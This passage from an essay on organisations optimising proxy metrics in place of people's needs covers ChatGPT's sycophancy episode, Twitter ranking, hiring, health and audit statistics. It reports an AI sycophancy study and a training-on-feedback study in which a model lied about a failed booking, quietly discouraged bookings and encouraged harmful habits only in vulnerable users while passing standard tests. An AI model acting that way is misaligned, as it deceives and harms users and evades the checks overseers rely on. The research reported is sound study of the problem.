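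OpenAI and the Times give different accounts of how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. If OpenAI is right, it mainly lacked a measure of the problem, but if the employees are right, people inside the company had already identified it and the company gave more weight to the metrics.

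The rollback was also only partial. It restored a version from late March, which OpenAI kept for its gains in maths, science and coding. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March update was one of them.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, consider an opt-in trial phase for some updates, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The first promise is probably the most valuable, because it lets staff overrule the metric. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate click, but it is still a proxy for what users need, since someone may be very satisfied with an assistant that has simply taken their side for a year.

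The company also admitted that it had failed to announce the update proactively, having expected it to be subtle, and that its release notes lacked enough detail about the changes. Users noticed the problem because the flattery was blatant, and they might well have missed a milder change in the same direction.

### What OpenAI says it optimises

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back because ChatGPT is useful.

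Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, and that by April 2025 daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure there. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

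None of this shows that anyone made the model more flattering to meet that target. There are honest ways to attract users, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that in December Altman ordered a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delayed work on advertising and AI agents. The episode does show that a safer product can look like a failure when judged by usage.

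OpenAI made firmer commitments in 2026. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it says "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and puts user trust ahead of revenue. Business Today (2026) reported that by February OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT, while Anthropic had promised to keep its own assistant free of them. In March, when explaining its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI pointed to a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit and not revenue. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), published the same month, presented tests of how well models follow the Model Spec.

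Published commitments are useful because outsiders can hold a company to them. But a commitment about time spent doesn't cover return rate. An assistant that talks to the man for four minutes every day would meet that commitment and still do very well on daily return.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from people's behaviour, and stated preferences, which people report themselves. Social media companies mostly rank posts by revealed preferences. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying, retweeting or staying on it for at least two minutes.

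*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of preference. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension hid and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed the person both sets, mixed in random order, and asked about each tweet.

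The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Users' answers | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets: all tweets | +0.06 |
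| Wanting to see such tweets: political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would seem angrier than a random new tweet about 63% of the time, and the reader would prefer the algorithm's tweet about 52% of the time, or 45% for political tweets. A figure of 50% would mean no difference.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform when an algorithm ranked their feed than when the newest tweets came first. The algorithm was clearly better by that measure, but users said it was slightly better overall and worse for politics. The case for substitution is therefore much stronger for political tweets than for the feed as a whole.

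Milli and colleagues simulated ranking by stated preference as a possible remedy. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten that person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry than the algorithm's. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

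That drawback may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, readers saw much less hostile content without seeing more from their own side. The researchers had only 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. A platform has far more, and might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome.

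The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit captured their feeds at a single point in time, so it can't show lasting harm. The researchers cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political polarisation over periods of up to three months.

### Training on approval, with simulated users

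Before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explored how far training on approval could go. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the ratings and repeated the process.

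In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model learned to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they wanted to travel in that weather. A user would find this harder to recognise as a failure.

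Another setting imitated therapy. Most simulated users rated good advice highly, but a few gave high ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habit, while still treating everyone else properly.

To see why, suppose that on average most users rate sound advice 0.8 and encouragement 0.2, while the vulnerable 2% rate sound advice 0.2 and encouragement 0.9.

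| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.214 |
| Encouragement only for the vulnerable | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802 |

The third policy has the highest average, so training pushes towards it. A manager looking at the average would see a small improvement, and 98% of users would have no reason to complain.

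Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the problem either. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

These experiments show that the mechanism can work but don't measure how often it does. No real person took part, and the researchers chose settings in which bad behaviour would be rewarded, one of which they describe as unrealistic. The models were also small and are now old. The result about the 2% is still worth taking seriously, because it doesn't depend on most users being easy to fool.

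### Flattering answers that people preferred

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports experiments with human participants. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and included only cases where the community had decided they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the figure may not describe current models.

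Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of those Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model over eight turns.

In the live conversations, people who got the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. In the imagined disputes, half of those who read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault in a message to the other person, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

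In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, which was not in the preprint, some readers were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Readers trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

The comparison was rather stark, though. According to the earlier version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one model in the live chat was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some participants may have preferred the first model because the second was unfair to them. The study had no neutral model, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement.

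The live study also used ambiguous conflicts, so nobody knows how many participants should have apologised. The evidence that flattery served people badly is clearer in the imagined disputes, where the community had judged the person to be in the wrong. All three experiments measured what people said they would do straight after reading or chatting, not whether they later made up with anyone.

### Whether coming back shows that the need was met

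OpenAI's reason for tracking whether users return is sensible up to a point. People who hire the same plumber twice were probably happy with the first repair. Users know their own lives better than a vendor does, and they can leave. A company that ignored their choices and decided what was good for them could also be accused of paternalism.

This reasoning works best when people can see the result. Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe or a piece of code soon finds out whether it works. But the man who left the dinner early can't compare his week with the one he would have had if the assistant had told him to ring his sister.

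Return visits are evidence of a met need only if people whose need was met return more often than people whose need wasn't. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a return = odds before × P(return | met) / P(return | not met).

Suppose an assistant meets the user's need in half of its conversations. If 60% of the users whose need it met return within a week, and 50% of the others do, knowing that a user returned raises the probability that the assistant met their need from 50% to about 55%. If flattery brings back 70% of the users whose need it didn't meet, the overall return rate rises from 55% to 65%, but knowing that a user returned now lowers that probability from 50% to about 46%.

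Heavy use is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The heaviest users may therefore include the people the vendor is helping least, though this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The MIT Media Lab concludes that both the model's behaviour and the user's can influence such outcomes.

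Asking people what they think of an answer doesn't fully solve the problem, because participants in Cheng's experiments rated flattering replies higher. A vendor could learn more by asking the man a month later how things stood with his sister, especially if it also surveyed a comparison group that had used a less flattering version.

People can also reasonably choose an assistant that takes their side. ChatGPT now lets users pick a personality, such as "friendly" or "candid". If the man picks a supportive one to cheer himself up, knowing it will go easy on him, no substitution occurs. But participants in the live study described the flattering model as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may change once they can see the flattery. Their experiments don't test this, because labeling advice as AI-written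 doesn't tell people that the AI tends to agree with whoever is asking.

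## How the substitution arises, and where the cases differ

The organisations in the seven cases range from a state Medicaid office to OpenAI, but the affected person never chose the metric. Some entries in the table are less certain than others because courts have not decided the allegations about insurance and hiring, and nobody seems to have studied what hospitals told the patients they ranked.

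| Affected person | Need | Metric | Who chose it | Who paid | What was hidden | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with several chronic illnesses | Care that prevents a flare-up | Predicted cost | Vendor, then hospital | Hospital | That the score meant cost | Researchers compared scores with medical records |
| Disabled or older person at home | Enough help with daily tasks | Hours or money set for a category | Government | Government | How answers led to the result | Lawsuits, an ombudsman |
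| Patient in a nursing facility | To stay until home is safe | Predicted length of stay | Insurer | Insurer, with Medicare money | The prediction's part in ending cover | Journalists, a Senate inquiry |
| Customer with a problem | A solution | Containment rate | Company | Company | That giving up can count as success | Surveys, advocates' research |
| Social Security caller | A correct answer after a bearable wait | Average speed of answer | The agency | Taxpayers | That callbacks count as no wait | A senator's test calls, an audit |
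| Job applicant | A proper look at her experience | Applications nobody has to read | Employer | Employer | Whether software scored her | Employer surveys, lawsuits |
| Chat assistant user | A candid answer | Approval and return visits | Vendor | Vendor, some subscribers | How much approval counted | Users noticed the flattery |

### The buyer is not the affected person

Vendors of screening software have to satisfy the employers who pay for it, not the applicants it rejects, so a vendor whose product saved recruiters' time while turning away good bookkeepers could keep all its customers. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, observes that vendors of hiring tools advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let outsiders check whether the tools predict job performance. When journalists tested one video-interview tool, it gave the same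 video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate.

Narayanan's explanation is that employers don't care how well the tools work. Ordinary interviews aren't very good at picking people either, so an employer may lose little by using a poor tool, which also cuts costs and offers a legal defence. This is a hypothesis, and it doesn't fit every employer. The recruitment firm that tried AI interviews on about 70,000 applicants, for example, let researchers follow what happened to the people it hired. Narayanan also notes that employers mostly use these tools for jobs such as retail and call-centre work, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them, so the people best placed to fix a bad tool are unlikely to be assessed by one.

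Health care has a similar split between buyers and patients. The National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* argues that investment has gone disproportionately into administrative efficiency rather than the harder problems of outcomes, equity and access.

A product can meet its user's need even when someone else buys it. Parents who buy a car seat, for example, care a great deal whether it protects the child. But people who pay for a service they use themselves may still not get what they need, as when a chat assistant flatters its subscribers.

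### Available data decide the target

A model can only learn to predict something that its data record, so a team may start with a vague goal and end up with whatever is available. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how this happened at a business they call CarCorp. One of them spent six months in 2017 working as a data scientist for its parent company. CarCorp collected details from people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. It wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The definition of quality changed several times:

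1. Some staff thought a good lead was someone with a decent salary, and others thought it was someone who wanted a car the dealer had in stock. They agreed on someone the dealer could finance.
2. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them.
3. Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, which left too little data for matching. The team turned to credit scores. It had these for about a tenth of its leads and hoped to predict the rest.
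4. The scores came as ranges, and ranges from different suppliers overlapped. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chance of a loan, so the team asked only whether each person was above 500.

The models did little better than a coin flip at sorting people with credit scores close to 500, and CarCorp halted the project. The case therefore shows how a target drifts, but not how the drift affects people. Quality was replaced first by whom a dealer could finance, then by whom dealers approved, and finally by credit score. Each step was sensible, but small errors add up. If each stand-in has a correlation of 0.8 with what it replaced, and the errors are unrelated, credit score has a correlation of only 0.8³, or about 0.51, with quality.

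Changing from matching to a cut-off would also have affected borrowers. With matching, almost everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer. With the cut-off, a woman with a score of 480 might never have reached one, even if dealers had lent to people like her before. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer, because it would have copied the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. The cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they usually turned down. The dealers were the customers, and neither version assessed whether the loan would suit the borrower who had filled in the form, such as whether she could afford the repayments.

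CarCorp was probably not unusual. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) describes data scientists making do with limited data and adjusting a target variable until they consider it good enough. They weigh its validity against how well they can predict it, how simple it is and what it costs.

The same thing happens in medical research. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, examined ten papers, published between January 2023 and June 2024, whose authors had built tools to support doctors' decisions using the text of medical records. In three of them, the target variable didn't match the clinical goal:

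- One team wanted to recommend the best treatment for lower back pain. Its data showed which treatment each patient was referred for, but not whether it worked.
- Another wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the hospital's priority rules. It trained the model on past decisions that hadn't always followed those rules, because relabelling them would have taken too long.
- A third wanted to detect depression that doctors were missing in cancer patients. Its records identified only the patients a doctor had diagnosed.

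Suppose 100 of those cancer patients are depressed and doctors have diagnosed 60. A model that reproduces the records perfectly will identify those 60, perhaps sooner than a doctor would, but it will classify the other 40, the patients it was mainly built to find, as not depressed.

All three teams discussed the mismatch in their papers but continued because the data still allowed them to do something else. The referral and depression tools could make the process faster, and the back-pain team could test whether adding text from the records improved its predictions. These are reasonable research aims, but the change was unclear from the papers' summaries. The back-pain abstract still referred to "suggesting optimal treatments", so a hospital manager who read only the abstract would think the tool did what the team had first intended.

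Kernahan and colleagues accept that ten papers are too few to show how common this is. They also had to rely on what each paper disclosed, so they may have missed problems in the other seven.

### Pay and targets attach to the metric

Paying people by a metric draws their effort away from whatever the metric leaves out. Economists had usually modelled a worker with one task, for whom the main drawback of a bonus is the risk of losing income through bad luck. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks that compete for her time, only some of which her employer can measure. They also assumed that people will willingly do some work even on a fixed wage.

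Suppose a woman on a phone company's billing desk willingly works eight hours a day. She answers calls, at ten an hour, and investigates disputed charges. The company can count her calls but can't tell how much investigating she does. The number of problems she solves in a day is

5 × √(hours answering × hours investigating).

On a fixed wage, she doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she spends four hours on each task, as the company asks. She answers 40 calls and solves 20 problems.

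The company then adds a bonus of $1 per call. Answering calls now earns her an extra $10 an hour and investigating earns nothing extra, so she stops investigating. She also stays later, until the bonus no longer makes up for the nuisance. If the nuisance of working on after *T* hours is 5 × (*T* − 8) dollars an hour, she goes home after ten hours each day, having answered 100 calls and solved no problems.

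A bonus of one cent per call would also have stopped her investigating, since she had no preference to begin with. That is an extreme result, and it depends on her not caring about the callers and on investigation being essential. Holmström and Milgrom have a more general rule. If the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, the best bonus for each extra hour of the measured task is

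bonus = V − U × d,

where V is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, U is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one, and *d* is how many hours of unmeasured work each extra measured hour displaces. If V is $30, U is $50 and *d* is 0.5, the best bonus is $5. If *d* is 0.8, it is −$10, so the company would do best to pay her less the more she answers. When two tasks help each other, *d* is negative and a bonus is more worthwhile than it would be for the measured task alone.

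The model helps explain why so many firms pay fixed wages even when they could measure some of the work. It also suggests dividing the work differently. The phone company could pay one group a bonus for answering calls and another a fixed wage for investigating charges. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes how his work moved from a narrow focus on performance pay to the many other ways firms direct effort.

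An organisation has fewer of these options with software. An employer can pay someone a fixed wage and ask her to use her judgement, but training a model by optimisation requires a score. If the vendor also earns money from the metric, like the companies that Medicare pays for refusing requests, neither the training score nor the vendor's income directly rewards the unmeasured task.

### People come to treat the metric as the goal

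Someone paid a bonus per call may know that callers need more than a quick answer. Other people lose sight of the difference between the measure and the need. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call it "surrogation" when managers act as though a measure were the goal it stands for. In two experiments, they found surrogation more often when pay depended on one measure of a strategy than when it depended on several.

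An experiment described in *Surrogation* found that having a measure was enough to produce the effect, even without incentive pay. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) had 80 online workers play managers. Those on performance pay surrogated more than those on fixed pay, but it made no difference whether the imaginary company had a controlling or a flexible culture.

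Researchers have also looked for ways to reduce surrogation. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found less of it among managers who had helped select the strategy. Akinyele notes that taking part in the discussion may not be enough on its own. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) reports that more flexible measures helped when the business environment was changing quickly and investments had opportunity costs. In the brain-imaging experiment described in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, people who took longer to respond surrogated less. This correlation doesn't establish that telling managers to think harder would work.

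The best-known example is the bank Wells Fargo, which wanted long-term relationships with its customers and tracked them by cross-selling, or selling more products to the same person. Employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. An article in the NZ Herald argues that the bank never had a cross-selling strategy, only a cross-selling metric. But the bank also had demanding sales quotas and bonuses, so we can't tell from the scandal how much was due to surrogation (treating the metric as the goal) and how much to pay. The bank has since dropped its sales goals and begun using at least a dozen measures of its focus on customers.

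None of these experiments studied people who build or run AI systems, and the participants' decisions did not affect real customers. Surrogation is also hard to recognise from outside. When the Social Security Administration called its average speed of answer the "average wait time", its staff may have come to believe the two were the same, or they may just have preferred the smaller number.

### Where the cases differ

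All four causes could operate in the same organisation, so identifying them isn't enough to decide what to do about a particular case. Three other questions are more useful.

| Case | Was the need on record? | Could the person leave? | Did anyone know of the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient ranking | Largely, in diagnoses and blood tests | Not because of a score she couldn't see | No sign of it before the 2019 study |
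| Home care | Partly, in the assessment | No, except by paying privately | Yes, recipients and some assessors |
| Insurance | Largely, in medical notes | Only by paying for the care herself | Disputed |
| Customer service | Often not | Yes, perhaps without her refund | Often nobody checks |
| Social Security phone line | Waiting times, but not whether automation helped | No | The agency had the waiting times |
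| Hiring | Not for people rejected unread | Yes, to another employer | Most employers in one survey |
| Chat assistants | Rarely | Easily | Disputed |

The target can be fixed sooner when the need is already on record. Obermeyer's team could train a new model to predict illness because the hospital already had the data. A chat vendor would first have to pay to collect data on its users' needs, because its logs don't show whether a user who quarrelled with his sister ever called her.

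Telling people what a system optimises may be enough for many of those who can leave it. A user who learns that her assistant favours answers people like can discount its praise or try another one. A woman on a state home-care programme can't take her 24 hours elsewhere, so she needs someone with the power to change the result. Shift Project's *Business Model Red Flags*, a guide for company leaders, lists unequal power and limited opportunities to contest a decision among the conditions in which algorithms can harm people. Job applicants are in between because they can apply elsewhere, but the next employer may use the same vendor.

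The most important difference between the cases is probably whether anyone knew of the gap. If nobody knew, measuring the gap can be enough to start a repair, as when the maker of the patient-ranking software worked with the researchers on a new target. Another study will do much less to change an employer who already knows that the filter rejects qualified people and keeps it to save time. That employer needs a reason to act, such as legal liability or a different contract with the vendor. Some Australian home-care assessors could already see wrong results, so they need the power to correct them.

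### Whether cost and speed are legitimate goals

An organisation accused of substitution can fairly answer that it has every right to care about cost and speed. A home-care programme that spends its whole budget by October can't help anyone in November, and callers want short waits too. Watching costs also doesn't force managers to forget everything else. FM magazine's *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics* describes research in the medical devices industry on how managers try to reconcile demands for low cost, quality and service while keeping the higher goals in sight.

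The trouble starts when the organisation presents its own goal as the person's. Suppose a state can afford 24 hours of care a week for a woman whose assessor thinks she needs 32. It could write to her, "You need 32 hours and we can pay for 24," or, "We have assessed your needs at 24 hours." She gets the same care either way. After the first letter, which is honest, she can ask a charity for the other eight hours, or ask her representative to support a bigger budget. After the second letter, she has to dispute the assessment, and her family may believe it and stop looking for help. If the state records only the hours it funds for each person, legislators will see a programme that appears to meet every need.

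Passi and Barocas discuss "financial-aid leveraging", in which an American university predicts how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. The university could give a poor student a scholarship covering her full tuition of $20,000 a year, or split the money into four $5,000 awards for wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Those four students would each pay the remaining $15,000 a year, bringing in an extra $240,000 over four years. A university needs income, and other businesses offer discounts to win customers. But an applicant with little money will reasonably assume that "financial aid" goes to people who need it. If the university called it a discount for students likely to go elsewhere, she would know not to count on it.

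Being open about the goal doesn't make the result fair. The state also can't write the honest letter unless somebody has recorded the 32 hours, and officials may prefer not to have that number on file because the woman could use it in an appeal.

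## How to test whether a system has replaced the need

When an organisation keeps no record of what people need, someone has to find out. A deployer, an outside auditor and a journalist can follow the same procedure, but outsiders may be unable to finish it because the later steps require records or powers they lack. For example, a phone company may know that its support bot marked 10,000 contacts closed last month, but not how many of those customers had their problem solved.

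An ordinary AI audit may not show whether a system has replaced the need. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for checking whether AI systems meet ethical principles. About 57% assessed the model, 43% assessed its output, and only 25% assessed how users interacted with the output (some assessed more than one). A company could do well on most of these measures without anyone asking a customer whether she got her money back.

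### Write the need profile before looking at the data

For this step, the auditor needs access only to the affected people. The auditor asks them what they need and what would show that they had got it. If a company charged a customer twice, her profile might say that the money is back in her account within a week, that she didn't have to ask again, and that the duplicate charge is not on her next bill.

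In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues also recommend deciding, before looking at the data, what an ideal algorithm would predict. Someone who has already seen the company's data will be tempted to define the need by whichever variables it happens to include.

People who gave up on the system may know more about how it fails than current customers do, though they are harder to find. Advice centres, patient groups and unions can often reach them. If experts and affected people disagree about the need, the auditor can write a profile for each view and test the system against both. If the system fails both tests, it has a problem regardless of which view is right.

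### Find the working goal

The next step, finding out what the system actually optimizes for, usually requires internal documents. The model's technical documentation should name its target variable. Dashboards show which numbers managers watch, the vendor's contract shows what the vendor is paid for, and the bonus scheme shows whether a team leader loses pay when more customers reach staff.

The metric used to train a system may differ from the one that determines payment. The vendor might have trained the bot on customers' ratings while the phone company pays for each closed contact. To see which metric takes priority, the auditor can look for a decision where the two favored different choices and check what the company did.

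*Measurement as Bricolage* describes how data scientists sometimes swap one target for another, so abandoned targets are also worth asking about. If the phone company tried "refund received" and settled for "chat closed", somebody there knew the two were different. *Measure*, from the American standards agency NIST, recommends that organisations document the metrics they considered but didn't use, and any risks they decided not to measure and why. An auditor can ask for both lists.

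The playbook includes a table for recording the answers, which, according to TechTarget, lists the algorithm, its ideal target, its actual target and the risk of bias. Outsiders can fill in some of this from marketing material, court filings and freedom of information requests, but they will rarely see a bonus scheme.

### Ask what the metric would show if the person gave up

Anyone who knows how the organisation defines its metric can check from a desk whether it gets worse when a person gives up. None of the following metrics does. If a customer gives up on the phone company's bot, the containment rate goes up. A caller who hangs up on the Social Security line is left out of the line's average speed of answer. A patient who stops going to the doctor costs less, so a model trained on cost will rank her lower.

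*Statement 12* of the Australian government's standard for AI systems warns that relying on a single metric could lead to false confidence, and says agencies should verify that their metrics correctly reflect errors, failures and successes.

The question is less useful for chat assistants. Return visits correctly fall when users give up, but flattery can raise them. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes another thought experiment that helps here, the Oracle Test, which Chouldechova and colleagues devised while studying child welfare. It imagines a model that predicts its target perfectly and asks what concerns would remain. An assistant that perfectly predicted which reply would bring a user back might still never tell him that he owed his sister an apology.

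Both thought experiments can show that a metric could miss the need. Finding out how often it does takes data.

### Choose a test by what the records hold

| What the records hold | Test | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's score and need | Compare need among people with equal scores | Individual records |
| Closed or rejected cases, but not whether the need was met | Follow up a random sample | The full list of cases, and permission to contact people |
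| No outcome for people the system screened out | Let some through at random | Control of the system |
| Results for people served with and without the system | Compare the two groups | Records of who was in each group |
| Nothing that an outsider can see | Test callers, matched applications, complaint records | Whatever the public has |

### Compare people with equal scores

If a score measures need, people with the same score should need about the same amount of help. The auditor sorts everyone into narrow bands by score, then compares the average need of different groups within each band. With N as need and S as score, the gap between groups *a* and *b* is

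D(s) = E[N | S = s, group a] − E[N | S = s, group b].

The gap matters most near the cut-off, where it determines who gets help. If rural patients there go on to average nine days of serious illness and urban patients average six, the score understates rural need. Obermeyer's team used this test to compare patients by race, but it works for any recorded grouping, such as distance from the clinic or first language.

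Equal averages across groups aren't enough to pass. Every band might contain the same mix of people with one day of illness and people with fifteen, whatever their group. The score would then treat the groups alike but be nearly useless for identifying who is ill. The auditor should therefore also check how much need varies within each band and count how many of the people in greatest need fall below the cut-off.

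The record of need is itself a proxy, so Guerdan and colleagues suggest testing a model against several outcomes that experts consider reasonable, not just the one it predicts. If diagnoses, blood tests and emergency visits all show the same gap, a quirk in one of them is unlikely to explain it. But all three could miss people who never see a doctor.

The test can also be hard to run, because scores and outcomes often sit in separate systems or nobody saved the scores. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) met both problems when they tested proxies at Meta, and they report in *proxymate* that the analysis was quick once they had assembled the data.

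### Allow for decisions that change the outcome

An equal-score test can go wrong if the system's decision has already affected the outcome. Suppose one patient would have had ten days of serious illness, but a nursing programme cut that to two. Another patient, who wasn't on the programme, was ill for five days. The records make it look as if the hospital helped the wrong person.

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, gives an example from the 1990s. A model trained on Pittsburgh-area hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma had a low risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients aggressively. But a doctor using the model to allocate beds would have put them near the back of the queue, depriving them of the treatment that was keeping them alive. The doctor needed to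 know what would happen if every patient got the same treatment. Better data would not have helped, because the data were already right about what had happened.

A decision can also change how well the proxy works. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the synthetic copy of the hospital's records that Obermeyer's team had released. They classed each patient as high or low in illness and high or low in cost. Among all patients with high illness, 38% had low costs, so the proxy failed to identify them. Among those with high illness in the group of 452 patients enrolled in the programme, only 13% had low costs. The opposite error was more common in the enrolled group, where 64% of patients with low illness had high costs, compared with 37% of all patients with low illness.

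One explanation is that the programme raised costs by giving people more care. But the hospital chose patients partly for their high predicted costs, so many would probably have been expensive anyway. Either way, an auditor who looked only at enrolled patients would conclude that selecting patients by cost misses few people who are ill. The finding probably doesn't undermine the 2019 results on race, because Obermeyer's team had found that the programme did not affect Black and White patients differently.

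The simplest remedy is to measure need before the decision takes effect. If that isn't possible, the auditor can compare people who received the same decision, though those people may differ in ways the records don't show. Statistical corrections exist, but they depend on assumptions about how often the proxy is wrong. One version that Guerdan's team tested assumes that some people are certain to have the outcome. It did badly on data from an Oregon health insurance lottery, where the highest estimated risk was only about 85%.

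### Follow up a random sample of closed cases

The phone company has no record of customers' needs to compare with its closed contacts, so the auditor has to ask the customers. They draw 400 of the 10,000 contacts at random, wait long enough for any refund to arrive, and ask each customer a question taken from the need profile. "Is the $60 back in your account?" is better than "Were you satisfied?" because a polite customer may say she was satisfied when she has only been promised the refund.

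Suppose that 124 of the 400, or 31%, still have their problem. With *p* as that share and *n* as the sample size, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.31 ± 1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69/400) = 0.31 ± 0.045.

The true share is therefore likely to be between about 26.5% and 35.5%, or 2,650 to 3,550 customers. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. A sample of 400 from a million closed contacts would give almost the same percentage range, because the total number of contacts hardly affects it.

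The interval is much wider for a small part of the sample. If 50 of the 400 contacts were billing disputes and 16 of those remain unresolved, the unresolved share is 32%, but the interval runs from about 19% to 45%. To estimate the share for billing disputes as precisely as for all contacts, the auditor needs about 400 billing disputes. Collecting that many is often worth the effort because, as Darmon and colleagues point out, a proxy that works for the population as a whole may fail for particular groups.

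Some customers won't reply, and the formula doesn't account for them. If only 300 of the 400 answer and 93 report an unsolved problem, the rate among those who answered is still 31%. But the rate for the full sample could be anywhere from 23%, if all 100 of the others had their problem solved, to 48%, if none did. Following up with those 100 people by phone and letter may improve the estimate more than drawing another few hundred names.

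The sample also has to be random. At Meta, Darmon and colleagues estimated how common scam accounts were on a messaging platform. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 accounts from a queue in which suspicious accounts were heavily overrepresented, and 31.9% of that sample were scams. After the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the whole platform, the estimate fell to 3.0%. Meta altered the published figures slightly for confidentiality, and the researchers treat 3.0% as the best available estimate rather than the true rate. An auditor who judged the phone company's bot by customers who had complained could be wrong by as much.

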